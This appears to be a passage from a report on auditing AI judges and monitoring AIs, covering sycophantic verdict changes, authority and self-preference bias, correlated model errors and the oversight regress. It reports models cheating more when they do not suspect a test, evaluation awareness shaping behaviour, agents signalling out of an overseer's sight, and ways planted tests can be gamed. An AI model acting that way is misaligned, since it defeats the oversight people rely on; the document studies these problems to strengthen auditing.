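The judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% against the AI persuader, depending on the task. About half of the original verdicts still stood after ten turns with the persuader, so the higher figures probably include verdicts that changed and then changed back.

Asking an AI judge the same question again is a poor test of how well it will resist pressure. Without pushback, all nine models changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a question or altered it trivially. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest, at 2%, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure.

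GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts after a single scripted challenge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 7%. Grok-4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models held their verdicts best overall, but they were also the only models the researchers ran with reasoning switched on. The ranking may therefore reflect that setting more than which company made the model.

Where the right answer was known, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, as did 70% of those against the persuader. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the models' tendency to please overpowers any accurate reassessment. But the pressure may simply have changed right and wrong verdicts at about the same rate. A judge that was right 60% of the time and then changed verdicts at random would also make about 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. That would still be a serious problem for an auditor, because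 the alert recipient would learn almost nothing about the case from a changed verdict.

The researchers chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts the judges changed under scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the share they changed when they faced the persuader was about the same. The study has no human comparison, so it cannot show whether a human auditor would hold out longer. Newer models may do better. An organisation can avoid much of the problem by allowing one written reply instead of an open-ended argument.

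Disagreement among the nine models before anyone applied pressure was the best of the easily measured warning signs. The more evenly they split on a case, the more likely each one was to change its verdict later. An organisation could send closely split cases straight to a person.

### Deference to authority and hidden reasons

A label saying where an answer came from can sway an AI judge, even without any argument. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models chose between two answers, each labeled with a source. They preferred answers labeled as coming from experts, followed by other people, AI systems and unknown sources, in that order. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, swapping an "expert" label with an "unknown" one changed how often it chose the first answer by 18 percentage points. The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their written explanations.

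*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found a similar hierarchy when people with different levels of expertise endorsed answers to scientific, legal and medical questions. An observer with this bias might give a chief executive's explanation more weight than a junior reviewer's. Its report would read as if only the evidence had mattered, so checking the observer's stated reasoning would not expose the bias. The matched-file test used to find bias in judges probably would, because the tester could give the observer the same explanation under two job titles.

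Citations have a less predictable effect. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, invented citations or none. Both kinds of citation increased the models' errors. The effect was strongest when an invented citation accompanied a true claim, which raised error rates by 3 to 22 points. Perhaps the models noticed something wrong with the citation and rejected the claim along with it, since simple deference to the citation would have led them to accept the claim. An AI auditor could likewise reject an honest overseer's explanation because she misremembered a reference.

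Persuasive language can also sway AI judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), they gave higher marks to mathematics solutions that included it. GPT-4o was the least affected, but the marks it gave still rose by up to 4.2%.

There is less evidence about unequal treatment of groups. Khurana and colleagues also varied the names of the cited authors to suggest different countries, and found a negligible effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because a name in a citation is a weak cue. An observer that reads a reviewer's messages all day gets stronger cues from her writing, and might mistake a second-language speaker's blunt phrasing, or an unfamiliar dialect, for stress or hostility. Before using the observer, the organisation should test for this by rewriting the same messages in different varieties of English and checking that the alerts do not change.

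### Preference for similar models

When a radiologist overrides an AI system, an AI auditor has to judge whether the override was justified. The auditor could be biased against the radiologist if it favours AI output that resembles its own.

Many AI judges favour their own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in all the judges it tested, which work with images as well as text. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen also favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings. However, *UDA* (2025) compared judges on a common set of questions and found self-preference ranging from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers.

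As *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, a judge may give its own answers high scores simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent measure of quality:

self-preference = the judge's score for its own answer − the independent score for that answer

If a judge gives its own answer a 9 and a rival's a 7, the gap is 2 points. If the independent score for the judge's answer is 8.5, only half a point of that gap is self-preference.

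A judge can also side with another model because both make the same mistake, even if it doesn't prefer that model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges marked answers as correct when they matched their own, even if both were wrong. As a result, they overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underestimated models more accurate than themselves.

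If an AI observer makes the same errors as a radiologist's diagnostic AI, it will count her correct overrides as mistakes. The better she is at catching the diagnostic AI's errors, the more biased she will look. Using an observer from a different company should reduce the problem, though perhaps not by much.

Asking the observer to check its own work is not a reliable fix either. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected errors in their own text less often than the same kind of error in text from outside. The shortfall averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

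### Shared blind spots

An obvious response to an unreliable auditor is to add more auditors. Suppose three AI auditors each miss 10% of compromised decisions, and a decision is caught if any one of them flags it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a compromised decision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of cases fool every auditor. The share of cases that n auditors miss together is

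s + (1 − s)qⁿ

where s is the share that fools everyone and q is each auditor's miss rate on the rest. For a single auditor to miss 10% overall, q must be about 5.3%.

| Number of auditors | Missed if misses are independent | Missed if 5% of cases fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

A second auditor is well worth adding, but a third barely helps, and no number of auditors can bring the miss rate below 5%. Each extra auditor also adds false alarms, as each extra test does in the Chinese tender systems.

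The 5% is realistic for at least one task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

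Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics to convert k overlapping votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and by the same formula any number of them would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

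This experiment used the majority vote among 100 people as the right answer, and Kohli included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the "errors" may therefore be defensible readings that the models share. But the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and about two on a separate task with clearer answers.

Using models from different companies did surprisingly little to make their errors less correlated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

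Other studies have also found that models tend to make the same errors. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on one set of questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, so pairing the two best available models may be a poor choice.

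Recent models still tend to make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a judge that, unlike the others, returns only probabilities, not text. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the other three repeated its error 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Part of this overlap may come from a difference in standards, since all of these judges were harsher than the human raters on most of the graded scales and would therefore "err" together whenever the humans were lenient.

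Some published correlations exaggerate how much AI models share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But forecasters share some errors just because the future is uncertain. If two careful forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors will be identical even if neither made a mistake.

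Shared errors also make an overseer's right to appeal less useful. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people independently at random, 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Similarly, if one AI observer flags a reviewer for an unusual but sound way of working, every other observer she appeals to could flag her too.

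An auditor that uses different evidence should add more to an audit than another model reading the same file. A duress code, for example, conveys information that no model could extract from the record of a decision. People may also be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes, although this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

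### Observers that suspect a test

Before using an observer AI, an organisation would want someone to certify that it works by giving it cases with known answers and measuring how many it gets right. The result could be misleading if the observer behaves differently on cases that look like tests.

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to Phoenix (凤凰网). A model can consider that possibility without believing it or changing what it does.

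There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during its own audits and found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

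Another forum user, peralice (2026), ran a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

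These figures can illustrate the problem for a certifier. If an observer suspects a test in a share t of cases, its overall rate of bad behaviour is

t × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − t) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose an AI observer misbehaves in 7% of cases when it suspects a test and 34% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the certifier's cases, the certifier will measure a rate of about 8%. If it suspects one in only 10% of its real work, the true rate there will be about 31%. An observer secretly loyal to its owner would have even more reason to behave well during certification.

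An observer's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't undermine its certificate if it is equally suspicious at work, or if it behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. But an observer that always suspects a test may dismiss real coercion as a drill. Real coercion is so rare that most of the threats an observer encounters may be drills. If 99 of every 100 threats are drills, an observer that dismisses them all will be right 99% of the time but miss every real one. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it treated real people as part of a simulation.

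A certifier can measure how much test awareness affects an AI auditor by running the same cases with and without signs of a test. It can also use records of real decisions whose outcomes are now known, which should look less artificial than invented ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models could tell evaluation from real use, and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. If an auditor can easily tell a test from real use, a good test score deserves less weight.

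Reading the observer's reasoning would help only if the important steps appear in it. Phoenix reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Deciding to overlook an executive's suspicious message probably takes much less reasoning than solving a 40-minute problem. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

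Testing should therefore continue after certification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for introducing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing their authorisation repeatedly. An observer AI could start with a trial in which it reviews real decisions, but people check its alerts before anyone acts on them. Its certificate should expire whenever the company changes the underlying model, since Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reacted so differently to the same line of text.

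## Who audits the auditor: the regress argument and its answers

Somebody has to write the test cases for an observer AI, read its scores and decide whether to renew its certificate. That person could also be biased or corrupt, and so could anyone who checks on them. According to the regress objection, this means no observer AI can ever deserve trust.

### The argument and its history

The argument has four premises:

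1. Any auditor could be biased, corrupt or mistaken.
2. Such an auditor deserves trust only if another auditor that deserves trust has checked it.
3. Checks may not run in a circle, because each auditor in the circle would then indirectly vouch for itself.
4. Every chain of auditors is finite.

Suppose some auditor deserves trust. Then another trustworthy auditor must have checked it, another must have checked that one, and so on. No auditor may appear twice, so the chain needs a new one at every step and never ends, which is impossible. Therefore no auditor deserves trust.

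The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. There is good reason to look for a false one, because the same reasoning would imply that nobody should trust an accountant, a court or an airport checkpoint. The premise that the chain is finite is hard to dispute, but the others are open to challenge.

In a satire about husbands who put their wives under guard, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. About five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz compared the two views in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). If every level of guards needs another level above it, enforcement seems hopeless, since "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". But Hurwicz observed that many rules work fairly well in practice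 and looked for the reasons.

Recent work on AI has revived the argument. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that an evaluator can certify only the distinctions it can draw itself. Certifying that the evaluator is sharp enough would take a sharper evaluator, which faces the same problem, so the regress has "no privileged end point". Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, answers that human judgement must remain the final arbiter. This answer is circular for an observer AI, which exists to catch failures of human judgement. The EU AI Act's requirement that a human oversee each observer has the same drawback.

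### Auditors that nobody can bribe

Hurwicz's first suggestion was to use mechanical devices. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and the spikes need no guard. An AI company could similarly use a simple program, which nobody can bribe or threaten, to block a model's release until two reviewers have signed.

But the program only counts signatures, so it can't detect whether someone forced a reviewer to sign. Whoever maintains it could also change the required number from two to one. The company would still need to trust that person, though somewhat less than before, because changes to the program leave a record, unlike most changes of loyalty.

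*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) applies a similar idea inside an AI system. If a system monitors itself by reasoning about whether it is working properly, it relies on the same reasoning that may have failed, and checking the monitor would take another monitor. The paper proposes an interrupt that halts the system without first reaching a judgement. This could work for a fault with a simple physical sign, such as overload, but a biased decision has no such sign, so an observer AI has to rely on fallible judgement.

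Hurwicz also pointed out that some people are honest. He used the term "intervenors" for honest people who have the power to discourage misconduct in others, and he thought that well-functioning societies try to choose them as judges and rulers. An unchecked auditor can therefore deserve some trust, even though any auditor could be corrupt and an organisation may be unable to tell which candidates are honest. If 95% of candidates are honest and the organisation picks one at random, it can be 95% confident that its auditor is honest. Its confidence should be lower if corrupt people are especially keen to get the job.

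### Paying a monitor to be right

According to the regress argument, only a trustworthy auditor can make another auditor trustworthy. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, shows that an employer can make it profitable for a monitor to check carefully and report truthfully, without hiring anyone to watch the monitor.

The working paper, Rahman (2010), introduces the idea with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. Only Bob knows whether he has counted the money. If Ann pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

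Ann solves this by secretly taking some money from the till herself on a few nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the money to find out which report will earn his wage.

The full model has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. It works as follows:

1. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, tells him to shirk.
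2. Robinson doesn't know which instruction Friday received. He can check on Friday, which costs him 1 unit of effort, or rest.
3. Robinson reports that Friday worked or that he shirked.
4. The owner pays Robinson only if his report matches the instruction.
5. The owner pays Friday only if Friday's instruction was to work and Robinson confirms that he did.

Let μ be the share of occasions on which the owner tells Friday to work. Robinson earns 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking. If μ is 98%, these payments are about 1.02 and 50. A Robinson who checks will always give the right report, so his average pay is

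0.98 × (1/0.98) + 0.02 × (1/0.02) = 2

If he rests, he earns 1 whether he always reports work (0.98 × (1/0.98) = 1) or always reports shirking. Checking therefore earns him exactly 1 unit more, which just covers its cost, and slightly higher payments would make it the better choice.

The regress stops because the owner already knows the right answer and so doesn't need a second monitor. Robinson might still find a shortcut that the owner can't detect, but in this model such a shortcut must lead to the same reports as real checking, with the same probabilities, whatever Friday does. It therefore catches shirking just as well, so the owner has no reason to forbid it.

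The model assumes that Robinson and Friday care only about effort and average pay, and that the owner sticks to the contract and can afford the payments. The payment for catching a secret instruction to shirk grows without limit as such instructions become rarer. The model also assumes that Friday does as he is told. If a waiter stole from Ann's till on a night when she had taken nothing, Bob would lose his wage for honestly reporting the theft. In practice, an employer should therefore base the monitor's pay only on cases whose answers somebody has established in advance, including some known to be clean.

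Collusion is a more serious problem. If Friday tells Robinson what he was told to do, Robinson can give the right report without checking, and Friday can skip the work because Robinson will vouch for him. Rahman acknowledges this and describes a modified contract that discourages Friday from giving the information away, but with only one worker, nothing in the model can stop Robinson from buying it. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, points out that the owner and the worker could also make a corrupt deal.

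If a company tested its release reviewers this way, the list of planted cases would become very valuable, because a reviewer who bought it could catch every planted fault and approve everything else unread. The company could reduce this danger by having several people each write a few cases and keep them secret from one another.

### What a miss has to cost

Most employers would find it simpler to penalise reviewers for missing planted faults. Suppose that checking a case properly costs a reviewer $10 worth of effort. The employer plants faults in 2% of cases, and effort raises the chance of catching one from 10% to 90%, or by 80 percentage points. If the penalty for a miss is P, effort saves the reviewer an average of

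0.02 × 0.80 × P = 0.016P

per case. This has to be at least $10, so P must be at least 10/0.016, or $625. More generally, the smallest penalty that works is

P = cost of checking / (share of planted faults × gain in detection)

Such a penalty would be hard on good reviewers. A careful reviewer who handles 100 cases a week sees two planted faults and misses 10% of them, so she would lose $625 about every five weeks. The employer would have to raise her pay by at least $1.25 a case to compensate. If the law limited the penalty to $100, the employer would need to plant faults in 12.5% of cases, and reviewers would spend an eighth of their time on those cases.

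A penalty for misses also encourages reviewers to flag everything, since that catches every planted fault without effort. The employer can prevent this by planting clean cases as well and penalizing reviewers who flag them.

Even a well-designed penalty does little against a targeted bribe or threat. Someone who pays a reviewer to approve a particular AI model will tell her which model, so she knows that model's review is not a test. She can catch every planted fault, collect her full pay and still approve that model. Planted cases are therefore much better at exposing laziness and habitual bias than a single corrupt decision.

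### False bombs at airport checkpoints

Airports have used planted cases on a very large scale. Only an X-ray screener knows whether they are studying the bags or daydreaming. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when about 2% of images contain one than when half do.

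Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was an inserted image. This gives screeners feedback that their ordinary work rarely provides, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

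In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images from one European airport over four years. The system showed them to 728 screeners and was set to plant one in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 tests analysed.

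Screeners who scored higher on the planted images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half, which would take a screener with a 79% chance of passing to about 85%. This is good evidence that planted cases measure a skill that matters in real work.

But the scores overstated how well screeners detected real items, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted images. In earlier research, screeners had thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, which probably made some of those images easier to spot. The data also lacked a usable count of false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button at the slightest doubt would have scored very well.

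Buser and colleagues found that it took many images to tell one screener from another. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. On average, an airport needed 125 images per screener in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. It needed 481 for a reliability of 0.9, the ideal when a score affects somebody's job, but the average screener saw only 345. By the last half-year, most screeners were catching over 90% of the images and differed less from one another, so a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any screener saw.

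Planted cases can also make people better at finding real ones, but only similar ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search displays of L and Q shapes for a rare T or O. When the researchers added trials with one of these letters planted, students became better at finding that letter in ordinary trials, but no better at finding the other. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, but did not inspect more shapes overall. Reviewers who often saw planted examples of one kind of unsafe model might likewise get better at spotting only that kind.

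### When the monitor is an AI

An observer AI has no use for money, so an organisation needs something to replace the $625 penalty. A developer can reward the observer during training for catching planted faults and for passing clean cases. An organisation can also test several observers on the same cases and keep the best one, or write the penalty into its contract so that the supplier pays it. Each of these also creates an incentive to do well on cases that look planted, but not necessarily on the rest.

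Testing an AI observer is much cheaper than testing a person. The organisation can run thousands of planted cases overnight, and the results apply to every copy of the observer as long as the model, its instructions and its access to data stay the same.

Suppose the observer catches all 300 planted cases. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of catching them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. But this applies only to cases like the planted ones, and only if the observer doesn't treat them differently because it detects signs of a test.

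The difference can be large. Suppose that the planted cases resemble 90% of the compromised decisions that the observer will meet in real work. It could miss all of the other 10% and still get a perfect score. Its overall miss rate could then be as high as

(0.90 × 1%) + (0.10 × 100%) = 10.9%

Running 3,000 planted cases of the same kind would lower the first term to about 0.1% but leave the second unchanged. The organisation would do better to look for new kinds of cases, for example by asking outsiders to invent ways of pressuring a reviewer.

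Mahran's theory also implies a limit on what a failed test can show. An observer that passes can draw the distinctions the test requires, but one that fails may be able to draw them too, because an observer that can tell two cases apart can always act as if it couldn't. An observer that deliberately ignores an executive's threats could look exactly like one that can't recognise them. Testing behaviour alone may never settle which it is, though either explanation is a good reason not to use the observer.

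Another auditor helps only if it can distinguish cases that all the existing auditors treat alike. In Mahran's example, a judge reads only the final answers, so the judge cannot tell a sound solution from a flawed one that reaches the same answer. Giving this judge more problems doesn't help, but adding a judge who reads the reasoning does. Similarly, a company could pair an auditor who sees only the observer's verdicts with one who also sees the messages the observer based them on.

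### Auditors who check one another

Hurwicz imagined a form of circular supervision that might work, although the regress argument excludes it. Guard 1 protects a treasure while guard 2 watches him. Guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so three guards are enough for everyone to be watched.

If the only reason to believe each guard is another guard's word, the circle provides no evidence that any of them is honest, because three thieves could vouch for one another as easily as three honest people. The circle can still deter theft. Suppose a guard gains 100 by stealing and loses 300 if a colleague reports it. Stealing is then profitable only if the chance of a report is below one in three, so guards who expect their colleagues to report theft will stay honest.

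But if they expect silence, they will steal, and nothing in the circle determines which expectation they start with. Hurwicz noted elsewhere in the lecture that even a normally law-abiding person may not find it worthwhile to obey the rules when everyone else is breaking them. He called the circle successful if watching makes people truthful, which assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute.

If guard 3 honestly reports everything she sees, guard 2 has a strong reason to do his job, which includes reporting guard 1. Guard 1 then has a reason to behave too. But this arrangement depends on guard 3's honesty, and the circle only extends its effect to the other guards.

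Strulovici objects that people in a circle have indirect control over their own monitors, which makes collusion easier. Guard 1 can threaten to report guard 3 unless she goes easy on guard 2, who will then go easy on guard 1. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a related problem, where a corrupt official threatens to punish the one person who could report him. If the authorities step in only when they receive a report, the official can infer from their intervention that this person reported him, and he can carry out his threat.

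Monitors can still collude when they are not arranged in a circle. Strulovici analysed a chain in which each monitor investigates the previous monitor's accusation. The monitors care only about money, investigations cost something and sometimes fail, and a monitor who discovers a false accusation can sell his silence to the accuser. The reward for exposing the accuser must be at least as large as the accuser's fine, or the two will agree to hide the truth. But a large reward tempts monitors to make accusations without investigating, so the fine for doing that must be larger still.

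Suppose the reward is 100 and the next monitor always investigates, with an 80% chance of detecting a false accusation. The fine must then be at least 100/0.8, or 125. The next monitor's reward must also be at least 125, which requires a fine of about 156. By the eleventh monitor, the reward must be at least 931. With a limited budget, the incentives eventually fail, and the failure spreads back to earlier monitors because a monitor who expects no honest check has no reason to investigate honestly. Strulovici concludes that "no one" guards the guardians when rewards and punishments are limited and neighbours can collude.

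This is probably the most serious challenge to a chain of purely selfish auditors. It assumes that no monitor has ethical motives and that the only evidence about each monitor comes from the next one. One honest person in the chain can change the result, and so can a planted case, because whoever planted it knows the right answer independently. Investigators can also make collusion riskier. Rahman describes how New York's police assigned a few honest officers to join corrupt groups as informants, so no corrupt officer could be certain who would keep quiet.

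People who configure an AI observer can take bribes, even though the observer itself has no use for money. AI systems may also find their own ways to collude. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, cites research by Motwani and others in which agents communicated through signals hidden from their overseer. It recommends using different models for the overseer and the agent, and having separate organisations run some of the checks. The overseer's powers could also be limited to restricting what an agent may do or requiring further approval, so that a corrupt overseer could cause delays but could not give the agent more authority or authorise anything dangerous.

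Separation of powers is safer than a circle of auditors because no single body controls the whole process. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes that societies of AI agents have separate branches to make the rules, act on them and judge the results. For an observer AI, one body could set its standards and write the planted cases, another could run it, and a third could decide how to respond to its alerts. An executive who controlled only one of these bodies could not easily frame an innocent reviewer.

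Suppressing an alert might be much easier, because if the third body must agree before anyone acts, an executive who controls that body can block every alert. The company could allow any of the three bodies to send an alert to an outside recipient. The separation also has to be real, as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* acknowledges by calling for institutions that enforce it. Three bodies may not be independent in practice if they report to the same chief executive or all run on copies of the same model.

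### How certain an audit has to be

If an auditor deserves trust only when it cannot fail, no finite chain of auditors will qualify. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches this conclusion from computability theory in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Rice's theorem states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to safety because some programs are safe and others are not. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI able to audit a general AI must itself be general and therefore just as hard to verify, so adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level.

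This is a good reason not to promise a guarantee, but it doesn't show that auditing is useless. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but an organisation only needs to check the one observer it plans to use. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that someone can, in principle, verify a particular finite system at a particular moment. Verification becomes a problem again when the system changes itself, which is a reason to keep an observer's model fixed between tests. Some auditors can also be narrow. A program that compares reviewers' override rates could be short enough for a person to check line by line.

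A short chain of auditors may reduce the risk of a compromised approval to a level most organisations can accept. Suppose one approval in 1,000 is compromised and each compromised approval costs a company $10 million, for an average loss of $10,000 per approval. If each auditor catches 80% of the compromised approvals that the previous ones missed, the average loss falls to $2,000 with one auditor and $400 with two.

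| Number of auditors | Average loss per approval | Saved by adding the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | |
| 1 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $400 | $1,600 |
| 3 | $80 | $320 |
| 4 | $16 | $64 |

If each auditor costs $500 per approval, the company should hire only two. Nobody would check the second auditor, which is the regress argument's objection, but a third would cost more than it saved.

The figures in the table depend on the auditors making independent mistakes. If 5% of compromised approvals fool every auditor, the average loss can't fall below $500, however many auditors the company adds. An intelligent attacker makes this worse by looking for those cases. The 80% figure usually comes from planted cases, so the company must also trust whoever wrote them to some extent.

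This reasoning works best for harms that are limited and frequent enough to measure. A hospital can estimate how many bad readings its radiologists approve and what they cost. Nobody can measure how often a chief executive will try to seize power with AI, and a country might not recover if one attempt succeeds. It would be hard to defend stopping at two auditors in that case just because a third is expensive.

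### Where the chain could stop

Most real chains of oversight end with an institution that people accept without a further auditor. Hurwicz's main example is voters. Suppose the police and the elected officials who supervise them are both corrupt. Voters can remove those officials, which gives their successors a selfish reason to control the police. The voters don't need to be especially virtuous, because the corruption harms them.

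Voters can check officials only if elections are free and voters find out what is going on. They also choose officials only every few years, based on many issues, and they don't elect an AI company's release reviewers. The most awkward case is when voters like the misconduct. Hurwicz mentions Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a law that nobody enforced effectively. If most voters shared a judge's prejudice against immigrants, they might re-elect whoever protected the judge.

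An ambitious official can also end a chain of corruption. In another of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation and prosecuted the corrupt staff. The operation advanced these officials' careers and protected them from blame. But an official who wants promotion may prefer a dramatic case to a sound one, or pursue people a political patron dislikes, as could happen in China's anti-corruption system.

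Courts have safeguards that most auditors lack. Each side has a reason to expose the other's errors, judges usually give public reasons, and the loser can often appeal. A reviewer wrongly accused by an observer AI could demand to see the evidence. Still, judges are overseers too, and the asylum rulings in Miami show how widely their decisions can differ. Courts also hear only the disputes that someone brings. If a security chief deletes an alert about the chief executive, there may be no one who knows enough to sue.

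Public records let anyone act as the last auditor. Before testing its observer, a company could publish a digital fingerprint of the planted cases and their correct answers. Afterwards it could publish the cases, the answers and the observer's verdicts. Outsiders could then recalculate the score and confirm that nobody had changed the answers after seeing the results. Nobody would have to trust any single reader, because others could repeat the calculation.

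If 1,000 people read the results and each has an independent 0.5% chance of noticing a particular false entry, the chance that at least one will notice is over 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). But the readers may all leave the checking to others, or all lack the knowledge to recognise the same kind of error. The fingerprint would not reveal that someone had leaked the cases to the observer's supplier before the test. A hospital could not publish patients' scans without their consent, and France's ban on comparing named judges would make it a crime to analyse some records.

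Some alerts must also stay secret for a time. If a reviewer has used a duress code, publishing the alert could put her family in danger. A company could wait until she was safe, then show the full record to a court or an outside auditor. Meanwhile, it could publish yearly totals of its alerts and delayed approvals, combined with other companies' totals so that an attacker could not work out who had raised the alarm.
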